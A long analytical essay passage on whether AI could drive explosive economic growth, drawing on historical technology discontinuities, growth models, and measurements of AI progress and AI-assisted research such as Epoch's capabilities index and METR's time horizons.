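If explosive power quadruples every thousand years, it doubles every 500. An increase from 2 to 4,500 times the power of TNT is about 11 doublings, or some 5,600 years of progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates about 7,000 years from its data, and more than 3,000 if it assumes a linear trend or leaves out early gunpowder. The exact number is uncertain, but all of these estimates put the jump at thousands of years of progress. Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*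 (2015) reports that the best weapons had reached 5 million times the power of TNT by 1960. Growth therefore also sped up, to about 60% a year after 1945.

AI Impacts attributes the jump in explosive power to the fact that splitting atomic nuclei releases vastly more energy than rearranging atoms in a chemical reaction, with nothing in between that engineers could have developed first. A more common explanation is that a chain reaction starts only above a critical mass. Money and timing also mattered. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, physicists mostly came to think such weapons plausible only from about 1939. Within a few years, the US government had spent the equivalent of $20 billion to $26 billion in 2014 prices. There had been no small yearly investments beforehand because nobody had known there was anything to invest in.

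Costs, however, show no sign of a breakthrough in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. An additional nuclear bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 including development costs. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of the bomb. One proposed reason, in AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, is that people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most and usually find many small ones, which keeps progress on that measure smooth.

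Cost-effectiveness is a plausible measure of progress for industrial goods but a less convincing one for bombs. Generals in 1945 cared a great deal that one aircraft could destroy a city, and dollars per ton of TNT doesn't capture that. Still, for other technologies, a huge jump in physical performance does not have to bring a jump in cost-effectiveness, which usually decides how widely people adopt them.

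### Computing and the break of the 1940s

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) assembled data on 253 ways of computing, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. Its unit of computing power is the speed of a person who takes 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. For each device, Nordhaus estimated the cost of a standard amount of computation, including the costs of buying and running the machine.

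Between 1850 and 2006, the inflation-adjusted cost fell by a factor of about 7 trillion. Almost all of the decline came after the Second World War, so an average over the whole period would be misleading. The table converts his estimates into ordinary percentages.

| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computing | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years |
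| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years |

The best-fitting date for the break is 1944, though neighboring years fit almost as well. Until then, inventors had mostly refined machines with moving parts. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion added long columns of numbers in 75 seconds, while the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan took 120. Vacuum tubes switch currents without moving parts. The typical machine went from less than one cycle of operation per second in 1900 to 1939 to 25,000 in the 1940s.

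Nordhaus warns that his figures from before 1945 may contain large errors, and estimates for the same early machine differ by up to a factor of three. But a threefold error spread over the 95 years from 1850 to 1945 would change the yearly rate by little more than one percentage point, while the break in that rate is more than 30 points. The index also held up in a direct test, in which a 1.7-gigahertz computer performed long runs of additions and multiplications 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion in the index.

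The growth rate changed abruptly in the 1940s. The level also jumped, but by less for cost than for speed. The typical machine of the 1940s was over 90 times as fast as its predecessors, but a computation still cost more than a quarter as much as before because the first electronic computers were so expensive. Costs fell dramatically over the following decades.

The record after 1945 fits the exponential view much better. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes from the mid-1950s, Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce invented the integrated circuit in 1958 and 1959, and microprocessors followed in 1971. Costs fell quickly throughout, but the pace slowed by almost half between the first postwar decade and 1975–1985, for reasons Nordhaus could not identify, and then more than doubled.

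Nagy and colleagues disagree with his reading. They don't regard the breakpoints in their own series as technological revolutions, and they object that if one change of trend is allowed, nothing rules out another. This is a fair warning about forecasts, but a smooth hyperbola fits Nordhaus's historical data poorly. It would require the decline to get steeper every decade, whereas the decline became less steep from 1945 to 1985. Kurzweil's sequence of five computing technologies therefore includes one replacement that greatly changed the growth rate and several later ones that roughly maintained it.

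### Performance, adoption and economic effect

Mechanical calculators spread fastest while they were hardly improving. Manufacturers made 6,700 of them in the 1890s and 780,000 between 1911 and 1920, more than a hundred times as many. Over roughly the same period, the cost of a computation fell only about 1% a year. Offices had more bookkeeping to do, and the machines had become good enough to use.

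James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, long before steam had much effect on the British economy. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Nicholas Crafts (2004) estimated how much steam contributed to the growth of output per worker in Britain. He added the effects of having more steam engines per worker and of having better engines, each weighted by steam's share of the economy. Before 1830 the contribution was no more than about 0.02 percentage points a year. It peaked at about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, when high-pressure engines had made steam power much cheaper.

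An industry's productivity growth adds to national growth in proportion to its share of the economy, which explains much of the delay. If an industry makes up 1% of the economy and its productivity grows 10% a year, it adds only 0.1 percentage points to national growth. Until steam had spread widely, even excellent engines could add little to the average worker's output.

Electric power had a similar but shorter delay. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (Paul David, 1990) traces it from the first central power stations, which opened in London and New York in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, and their share took about two more decades to pass half. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

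Suppose electricity makes a factory 20% more productive. If 5% of factories are electrified after two decades, average productivity is 1% higher, a gain of about 0.05% a year, which is too small to notice. If the share rises to 50% over the next two decades, the gain is about 0.4% a year. Growth is then about eight times faster, even though the technology has not improved.

The surge came after half of factory power was already electric, so adoption alone cannot explain its timing. David argues that factories also had to be rebuilt around the new technology. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned every machine through shafts and belts. Owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and left the shafts in place. The bigger gains came when each machine got its own motor, which let managers arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-story buildings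 and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Owners whose old factories still ran well had little reason to rebuild quickly. David attributes about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of motors for individual machines.

Steam and electricity are among the most successful technologies in history, and historians study their delays because large benefits eventually followed. Technologies that never delivered such benefits get much less attention, so these two cases cannot show that a slow start is a promising sign.

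Computers followed a similar course. US productivity growth slowed after about 1973 and stayed low for about two decades, as Reed College's *Case of the Day* recounts, while the cost of computing halved every one to three years. The early gains came largely from making computers rather than using them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* reports that the computer-producing sector, with less than 3% of private output, generated a third of US TFP growth in the 1980s. In 1985, anyone using national productivity figures to judge how fast computers were improving, or computing prices to judge national productivity, would have been badly mistaken.

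## Whether fast progress in one field speeds up the whole economy

Most goods and services depend on many tasks, and faster progress on some does not speed up the others. Even very rapid progress in computing may therefore not speed up the whole economy.

As with the bottlenecks in AI research, a job can become at most ten times as fast if machines can speed up only 90% of it. If the machines double in speed every year, the whole job speeds up by 82% in the first year, 22% in the fifth and less than 1% in the tenth, even though the machines are still improving exponentially.

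### When a cheap input can replace an expensive one

Most of the economy is less rigid than this, because people can change how they make things. A shop can replace cashiers with self-checkout machines, though a builder can't replace bricks with software. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which also appeared in the dispute over whether AI researchers can do without more computing power. It describes how strongly buyers shift toward an input when it gets cheaper relative to others. If the relative price of computing halves, for example:

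| σ | Computing used, relative to other inputs | Spending on computing, relative to other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rises 41% | Falls 29% |
| 1 | Doubles | Stays the same |
| 2 | Quadruples | Doubles |

An input's share of spending roughly determines how much further improvements in it add to growth. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between inputs, is below 1, computing's share of spending falls as it gets cheaper. Further improvements in computing then add less to growth, and slow-improving work takes up more of the economy, an effect called Baumol's cost disease. If σ is above 1, the fast-improving input comes to account for most spending, so improvements in it add more to growth.

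### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, builds a growth model around this question. One input is labor, which grows slowly. The other is information capital, such as computers and software, which improves at a constant rate h. Leaving out wear and tear, output grows at the rate

g = a(h + sY/K) + (1 − a)n

where a is capital's share of income, s is the share of output that people invest, Y is output, K is the amount of capital and n is the growth rate of labor.

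If σ is below 1, *a* falls toward zero and output ends up growing no faster than the workforce. If σ equals 1, growth settles at a constant rate. If σ is above 1, *a* rises toward 1, and Y/K eventually rises at the rate *h*, which makes growth double exponential. Nordhaus uses "singularity" for the time when the economy grows more than 20% a year.

In his example, information capital improves 10% a year, the workforce is constant and σ is 1.25. Growth takes off after about 70 years. Workers' share of income falls toward zero, but their wages are rising 200% a year by year 80 because total income grows faster than their share shrinks.

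Nordhaus first checked whether consumers shift their spending toward products that are getting cheaper. Across 89 categories of US consumption since 1929, they tended to shift slightly away from them, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He then tested the production side:

| Sign of acceleration | What US data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labor (σ above 1) | σ was close to 1 | Ambiguous |
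| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | It rose almost 0.5 percentage points a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | It was, though the share of computers and similar equipment had recently fallen | Positive |
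| Official figures hide fast productivity growth | Industries outside information technology showed no broad acceleration | Negative |

Only two of the six tests pointed toward acceleration, both weakly. Nordhaus extended the trends in those two tests to the point where growth takes off in his simulation, when capital receives about 80% of income. He estimated that this point was roughly a century or more away.

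These tests can detect an acceleration already under way, but they are much weaker evidence against one that begins when machines learn to do work they could not do before. The trends up to 2014 reflect computers replacing clerks and bookkeepers, so extending them for a century assumes that AI will replace people at a similar pace.

### What the data since then show

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put capital's share of income in US private business at 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. At that pace, about 0.4 percentage points a year, the share would reach 80% around 2120. The share of income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even though computing power grew enormously, which is what a σ below 1 would produce.

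Growth hasn't accelerated either. According to FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from a US think tank, between 2002 and 2024 the American economy grew more than 3.5% only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, as it recovered from the pandemic. Growth was above 3.5% in most quarters of 2025, but FAI calculates that even a quarter at an annual rate of 5% would be within the normal range, while one at 10% would be outside it.

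Kurzweil attributes the missing growth to free digital services, whose value GDP leaves out. He uses one estimate that puts the value of Americans' time on Facebook in 2020 at $287 billion. That is a little over 1% of US GDP, less than a typical year's growth, so it would take many such services to hide a lasting acceleration.

### Steady growth from continuing automation

Aghion, Jones and Jones show in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018) how growth can continue even as fast-improving sectors keep shrinking as a share of the economy. In their model every task is essential, so the tasks that people still do limit total output. But machines keep taking over some of these tasks, and workers concentrate on the ones that remain.

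Suppose machines take over a constant percentage x of the remaining human tasks each year. If investment keeps up, output per worker eventually grows at the rate

x/(1 − σ)

With σ at 0.5 and x at 1%, growth is 2% a year. The share of tasks that people do falls toward zero, but in Aghion and colleagues' example they still earn about two thirds of all income because machine-made goods have become so cheap.

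In the model, automation can transform one industry after another while overall growth stays exponential. Growth depends on how quickly machines take over new tasks, and better machines for old tasks matter less and less.

Jones and Tonetti find evidence for this in US history. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already had, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023.

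Those numbers depend on how many tasks businesses have automated, which nobody has measured directly. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. If the true pace of automation was half that estimate, the gap between machines and people in private business could be as small as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6.

### How much weak links limit AI

Imagine that AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

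(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Half of all paid labor, a third of GDP | Just under +20% | +50% | +238% |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, partly because a review of many studies put the elasticity between capital and labor at about that value. The choice greatly affects the gain, which would be infinite at an elasticity of 1, and Nordhaus had found a value close to 1.

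The assumption that nothing else changes is also strong. If AI did half of all paid work, the people who used to do it could look for other jobs. If they all did the remaining work as well as the people already doing it, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be nearly 50%, more than twice as large as if nothing else changed. Weak links would still keep the gain finite.

Long-run growth depends on whether any tasks remain that only people can do. Jones and Tonetti mention caring for a confused patient at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Growth becomes explosive if machines can take over every task, but if there are 5% that machines can never do, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

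Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation and research speed each other up. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, and machines can eventually do everything, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. Even then, most of the acceleration comes late, when the last weak links disappear. For example, Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which one to invert.

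Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even the faster scenario is too slow. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier. The model may also miss a rapid acceleration because it uses one process of automation for both goods and research, so AI research can't advance faster than the rest of the economy.

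### Machines that can replace workers

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, survey what happens if machines can substitute for people in general. In the simplest case, output is

Y = AK + BL

where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are their productivities. Labor is no longer a bottleneck, because machines can build more machines. If A is constant, output grows exponentially, and probably fast. If A keeps rising, growth is super-exponential.

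Land and other natural resources might still be scarce even if everything else can grow. Trammell and Korinek show that if these resources receive 5% of income, output grows at the growth rate of technology divided by 0.05. Technology growth of 1% a year would then give 20% growth in output, compared with about 1.5% when capital receives a third of income and labor is the bottleneck. Growth would be extremely fast by historical standards but still exponential.

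They conclude that automating production would greatly raise growth even without automated research. The effects of automating research alone are less certain, because bottlenecks in research or production might remain.

### Research fields that help each other

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that growth becomes explosive if two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. First, progress in one field can speed up research in another. Better software can help engineers design chips, for instance, and better chips can speed up software research. Second, a richer economy can spend more on research in both fields.

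A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose chips and software both double in quality, and new ideas in each field become harder to find, which alone would cut its growth rate by 20%. Help from the other field raises the rate by 20%, and extra research money raises it by 10%:

- With only help from the other field, the rate is multiplied by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so progress slows.
- With only extra money, it is multiplied by 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88, so progress slows even more.
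- With both, it is multiplied by 0.8 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.056, so progress accelerates.

If the first doubling takes a year and this pattern continues, the formula gives an infinite value after about 19 years, a result that neither field could produce alone.

Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simulation to trends in AI progress. If AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other fields, the simulation produces a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent a singularity if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

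The simulation is simple, and the full automation of software research is an assumption rather than a forecast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also questions a common assumption in growth models, that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. Additional researchers help only if the work can be divided into useful parts, done at the same time and combined. A million AI researchers may run out of useful ways to divide the work, though according to the post, automating research would probably still produce a technological explosion.

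### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides agree that people limit output as long as some essential work needs them, but they disagree about how long that will last. In Jones and Tonetti's estimates, the share of tasks that machines had not taken over fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, a decline of about 1.7% a year. At that pace, the share would reach 5% around 2100. If AI made the decline ten times as fast, the share would reach 5% in about eight years.

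With σ at 0.3, the formula x/(1 − σ) gives growth of about 2.5% a year at the historical pace and about 25% at the faster pace. Even if machines could never do the last 5% of tasks, output per worker would rise almost sevenfold before growth slowed, provided that investment kept up. Permanent weak links rule out a singularity but still allow a very large burst of growth. If enough tasks cannot be automated, the burst would be smaller or would not happen.

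Investment could be the harder part, because an economy that grows 25% a year has to build factories, power plants and robots at a similar pace. Physical work also limits research. If a project needs one year of thinking and two years of experiments and construction, infinitely fast thinking only cuts the total from three years to two, which makes the project 50% faster. AI could reduce the physical work by simulating some experiments, running others at the same time and controlling robots that build the equipment. We cannot infer from past rates of automation how much this would help, because people have always had to do much of that work themselves.

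Rising wages are also a reason to expect the last human tasks to become targets for automation. If people are the bottleneck in a rich economy, their time becomes very valuable, and as Trammell and Korinek point out, rising wages make even expensive machines worth building. This makes permanent weak links less likely, except where people specifically want a human, as they may for childcare, sports or religious services.

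### Slow adoption

A technology may also be ready long before people use it widely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will probably transform the economy over decades. They distinguish advances in AI from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products. Organizations need time to change how they work, and safety rules slow the use of AI where mistakes are dangerous. There was a similar delay between the first electric motors and the redesign of factories to use them.

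Jones and Tonetti cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of his choices, estimated 0.7 points.

Nordhaus had already answered a similar objection from an early reader of his paper. He replied that steam and electricity made workers more productive, but a machine with human-level intelligence could replace them. Cutting a crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but once the last pilot is replaced, pilots no longer limit output. Machines could also take over automating further tasks, so past delays might be a poor guide to future ones.

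This reply applies only once a machine can do the whole job and people allow it to. An airline with an excellent autopilot still needs a pilot if the law requires one. Hospitals and airlines may therefore adopt AI slowly, however capable it is. But AI companies can use a new system in their own research as soon as it works. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, AI has to automate only 5% of the work in other fields. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay the benefits for most people, but it might slow AI research much less.

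## Whether AI progress is exponential or faster

If AI systems were already making AI research much faster, the effect should appear in measurements of AI long before it appears in national statistics. Two widely used series that track the leading models show that progress sped up in 2024, but neither clearly shows that the pace has kept rising since.

### Epoch AI's capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compiled by Epoch AI, combines results from dozens of tests into one score. Its scale is set so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. The earlier rate is less certain because scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

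The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 6.6 points above the previous record. That was about ten months of progress at the old pace, so there was a modest jump in scores as well as a faster trend. Non-reasoning models improved by only about 6 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models.

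Since then the pace has barely changed. The record in Epoch AI's scores rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167, which puts the rise since GPT-5 at about 16 points a year.

The newest models do not settle whether AI progress is exponential or faster. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model was nearly level with Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index. OpenAI also publishes its own version of the index, but thezvi finds that it has too few data points to tell whether the new model is on or above trend.

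Anthropic's models have improved faster than the frontier as a whole. thezvi suggests that this may partly be because Anthropic was catching up, and Epoch's scores support this. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 was 4 points behind the best model, and 13 months later Claude Fable 5 set the record. Over that time Anthropic's best score rose 19.5 points and the overall record rose 15.4, so closing the gap accounts for the whole difference, without assuming that AI is improving itself.

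These figures don't rule out a slow acceleration. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is too wide to reveal a difference of two points. If the pace had risen evenly from 14 to 16 points a year over two years, the index would have gained 30 points instead of the 28 it would gain at a steady 14 a year, and the difference would have been undetectable. If the pace had risen from 14 to 28, the index would have gained 42 points, and the acceleration would have been obvious.

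When a new technology replaces an old one, we would expect progress to step up once and then continue at a steady pace, as it did in computing in the 1940s. But an explosion could begin the same way, because its first few doublings can each take almost the same amount of time. Two years of steady progress are therefore only weak evidence against an explosion.

### METR's time horizons

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

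| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling times get shorter down the table, but a single step up in pace could produce this pattern as well as continuing acceleration could, because the periods overlap and each later starting date leaves out more of the slow years. When Epoch AI looked for a break in the series, it found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, around the same time as the step in its own index. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months, which is longer than 89 days. Some of them use a stricter 80% success rate, so they do not show that progress has slowed, but they do not support continuing acceleration either.

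In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. With a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% cut removes about a month of progress. Lowering only the end of a two-year trend by 20% would lengthen the doubling time from 89 to about 93 days, so the correction matters little for the trend.

A more serious problem is that the test no longer has enough hard tasks. As Ord notes, METR's longest tasks take a person 16 hours. A model that can do most of them might have a horizon of 20 hours or 200, and we can't tell which from the few tasks it still fails. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. The series is therefore least informative for 2026, when AI's contribution to research was growing fastest.

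### How the scale changes the curve

The ECI has been rising in a nearly straight line. Whether that means linear or exponential progress depends on what a point represents. Across models, a tenfold increase in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, goes with about 15 more points. The index's nearly linear rise therefore corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A rise of 15 points a year corresponds to a tenfold yearly increase.

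On this reading, the step in 2024 was large. Effective compute grows about 3.4-fold a year at 8 points a year, and tenfold at 15 points. At either pace, the growth rate does not keep rising.

METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so Epoch AI takes their logarithm, which grows roughly linearly, before checking for acceleration. Without this step, the horizons would seem to show exponential progress and the index linear progress, even though both track many of the same models.

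Ord shows how a choice of scale can even create a singularity. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. If an AI system's chance of failing in an hour of work starts at 10% and falls by 2 percentage points a year, its reliability improves in a straight line, but the time between failures follows a hyperbola:

| Year | Chance of failure per hour | Mean time between failures |
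|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 hours |
| 1 | 8% | 12.5 hours |
| 2 | 6% | 16.7 hours |
| 3 | 4% | 25 hours |
| 4 | 2% | 50 hours |
| 5 | 0% | Infinite |

In year 5, the system stops making mistakes on this kind of work, which is not an intelligence explosion. Ord points out that METR's time horizon is a similar measure. A system with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of computer tasks in the test, at any length, with perfect reliability, but it might still be unable to learn continually or come up with original ideas. A time horizon that grows faster than exponentially is therefore weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion than it sounds.

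Taking a logarithm causes less trouble, because if a measure becomes infinite at a certain date, so does its logarithm. The time between failures, however, can become infinite while the success rate never exceeds 100%.

AI progress can also be measured by cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a score 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The score rose modestly in the eleven weeks between the two launches, but the cost of a given quality of work fell by more than two-thirds. These are the company's own figures for one test, and costs can fall this quickly for a while without AI becoming able to do anything new.

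### How much computing power explains

AI has improved while companies have put rapidly growing resources into it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects estimates of that growth. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though data since 2024 are scarce. The world's total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and the staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year.

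Steady exponential growth in training compute and software efficiency could account for the whole of the index's steady rise. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, four- to fivefold annual growth would add 9 to 10 points a year. By one estimate, software efficiency triples each year, which would add another 7. The total is 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the index has gained. The trend can therefore be explained without a growing contribution from AI to its own development.

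The same calculation fails for the years before 2024, when training compute also grew four- to fivefold a year but the index rose only about 8 points. The calculation is too rough to show exactly how much each factor contributed. It also cannot explain why progress suddenly sped up, because steady growth in compute would not cause that by itself. A new way of training is a better explanation.

Software efficiency and computing power are also hard to separate. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work the paper discusses, found that many improvements in training methods help large models much more than small ones. An extreme version shows what this could mean:

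C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, better algorithms raise capability from 10 to 100 as A goes from 1 to 10, and after that they add nothing until companies have more computing power. In such a world, a million brilliant AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would soon run out of useful things to discover. But researchers may have concentrated on methods that suit large models because they expected models to keep growing. With a fixed number of chips, they might look for different improvements and find them.

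If training compute stopped growing and software kept improving at its old pace, the index would gain about 7 points a year by the calculation above. Software progress would probably slow too, because most research compute goes into experiments. An estimate for OpenAI in 2024 put final training runs at only 10% of its research and development compute. AI progress so far looks much like Jones's account of technology in general, in which exponential gains depend on exponentially growing effort.

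### AI's share of the research

According to the companies' own figures, AI now does a large share of their technical work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff moved from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about that report, Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, and each person's code output had risen eightfold by 2026. Using ratings made by its own models, Anthropic later estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, compared with under 1% in February.

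OpenAI reports similar changes. In July 2026 it said the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. In September it announced it had built an "automated research intern" that could complete well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in during more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours.

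All these figures are self-reported, and they measure how much work AI does rather than how much faster research advances. If coding takes up 30% of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the researcher works only 1.36 times as fast overall. Longer programs are not always better, and a company that can write code easily will write more code of little value.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold speedup in AI progress attributable to AI. This is among the most informative of the companies' findings, because Anthropic had the internal data and a commercial interest in showing that its models are useful. Twofold is a high bar, however, and the finding does not rule out a smaller speedup. The technology writer Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion that month in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, where he interprets OpenAI's results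 on real research tasks as flat.

Surveys of productivity suggest larger effects. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a METR survey of technical workers, who reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a survey of Anthropic's staff, who reported a fourfold gain. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. A METR experiment in 2025 found that AI tools had actually slowed down experienced programmers.

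METR has also tried to measure research results directly, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, contestants had made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements, and each 1% speedup had taken roughly 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on failed ideas. At that rate, the 33-fold gain took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to continue from a highly optimized version. At that point, AI agents had made only small contributions.

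GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In one test, the model has to reduce the training time of a small language model, and thezvi calls the improvement on this test a "huge jump". Results on some other tests got worse, and thezvi doesn't think the tests give a full picture. The threshold also doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's research now goes.

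### Is the feedback strong enough?

Arguments about whether AI is already improving itself often turn on definitions. METR (2026) notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, or for research without people. Feedback in the first sense clearly exists. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors therefore ask a narrower question, whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires

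(return to research) × (research gain from better AI) × (AI gain from better software) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort, the same ratio as λ/β. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. The last term is about 6.5, because a 1% gain in software efficiency raises the ECI by about 0.065 points. The loop sustains itself if a 0.065-point rise in the ECI raises research productivity by at least 1%, or about 15% per ECI point.

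To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and his co-authors compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 with Claude Opus 4.8 from May 2026, which scores 16 points higher. Studies had found no clear benefit from AI coding tools at the start of this period, and Anthropic's staff later reported the fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. They think even this is probably too high, partly because Anthropic's staff overestimated the benefit and partly because research also needs inputs other than labor. METR's survey found smaller gains, which work out to only 2% to 4% per point.

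But 9% is an average. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points and none in the first 8, the recent figure would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and his co-authors agree that the benefit is probably rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold also depends on how quickly software has been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The table keeps the assumption that research effort triples each year.

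| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (leading models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the calculation) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls to 7%, and a gain of 9% would already be enough. The surge in OpenAI's use of coding systems suggests a higher threshold. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and software isn't speeding up to match, the return to research is lower and the threshold rises. The calculation shows which quantities matter, but it is weak evidence about whether AI research is above the threshold. METR calls it "very loose" and a first draft.

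Even if the product rose above 1, the acceleration might soon end at a bottleneck, such as a part of the training process that AI cannot improve. Some improvements are also limited, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. AI is likely to help most where it can check results quickly, so progress in coding and mathematics might speed up while vaguer skills, such as judging which research to pursue, lag behind. METR's researchers discuss several such limits but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

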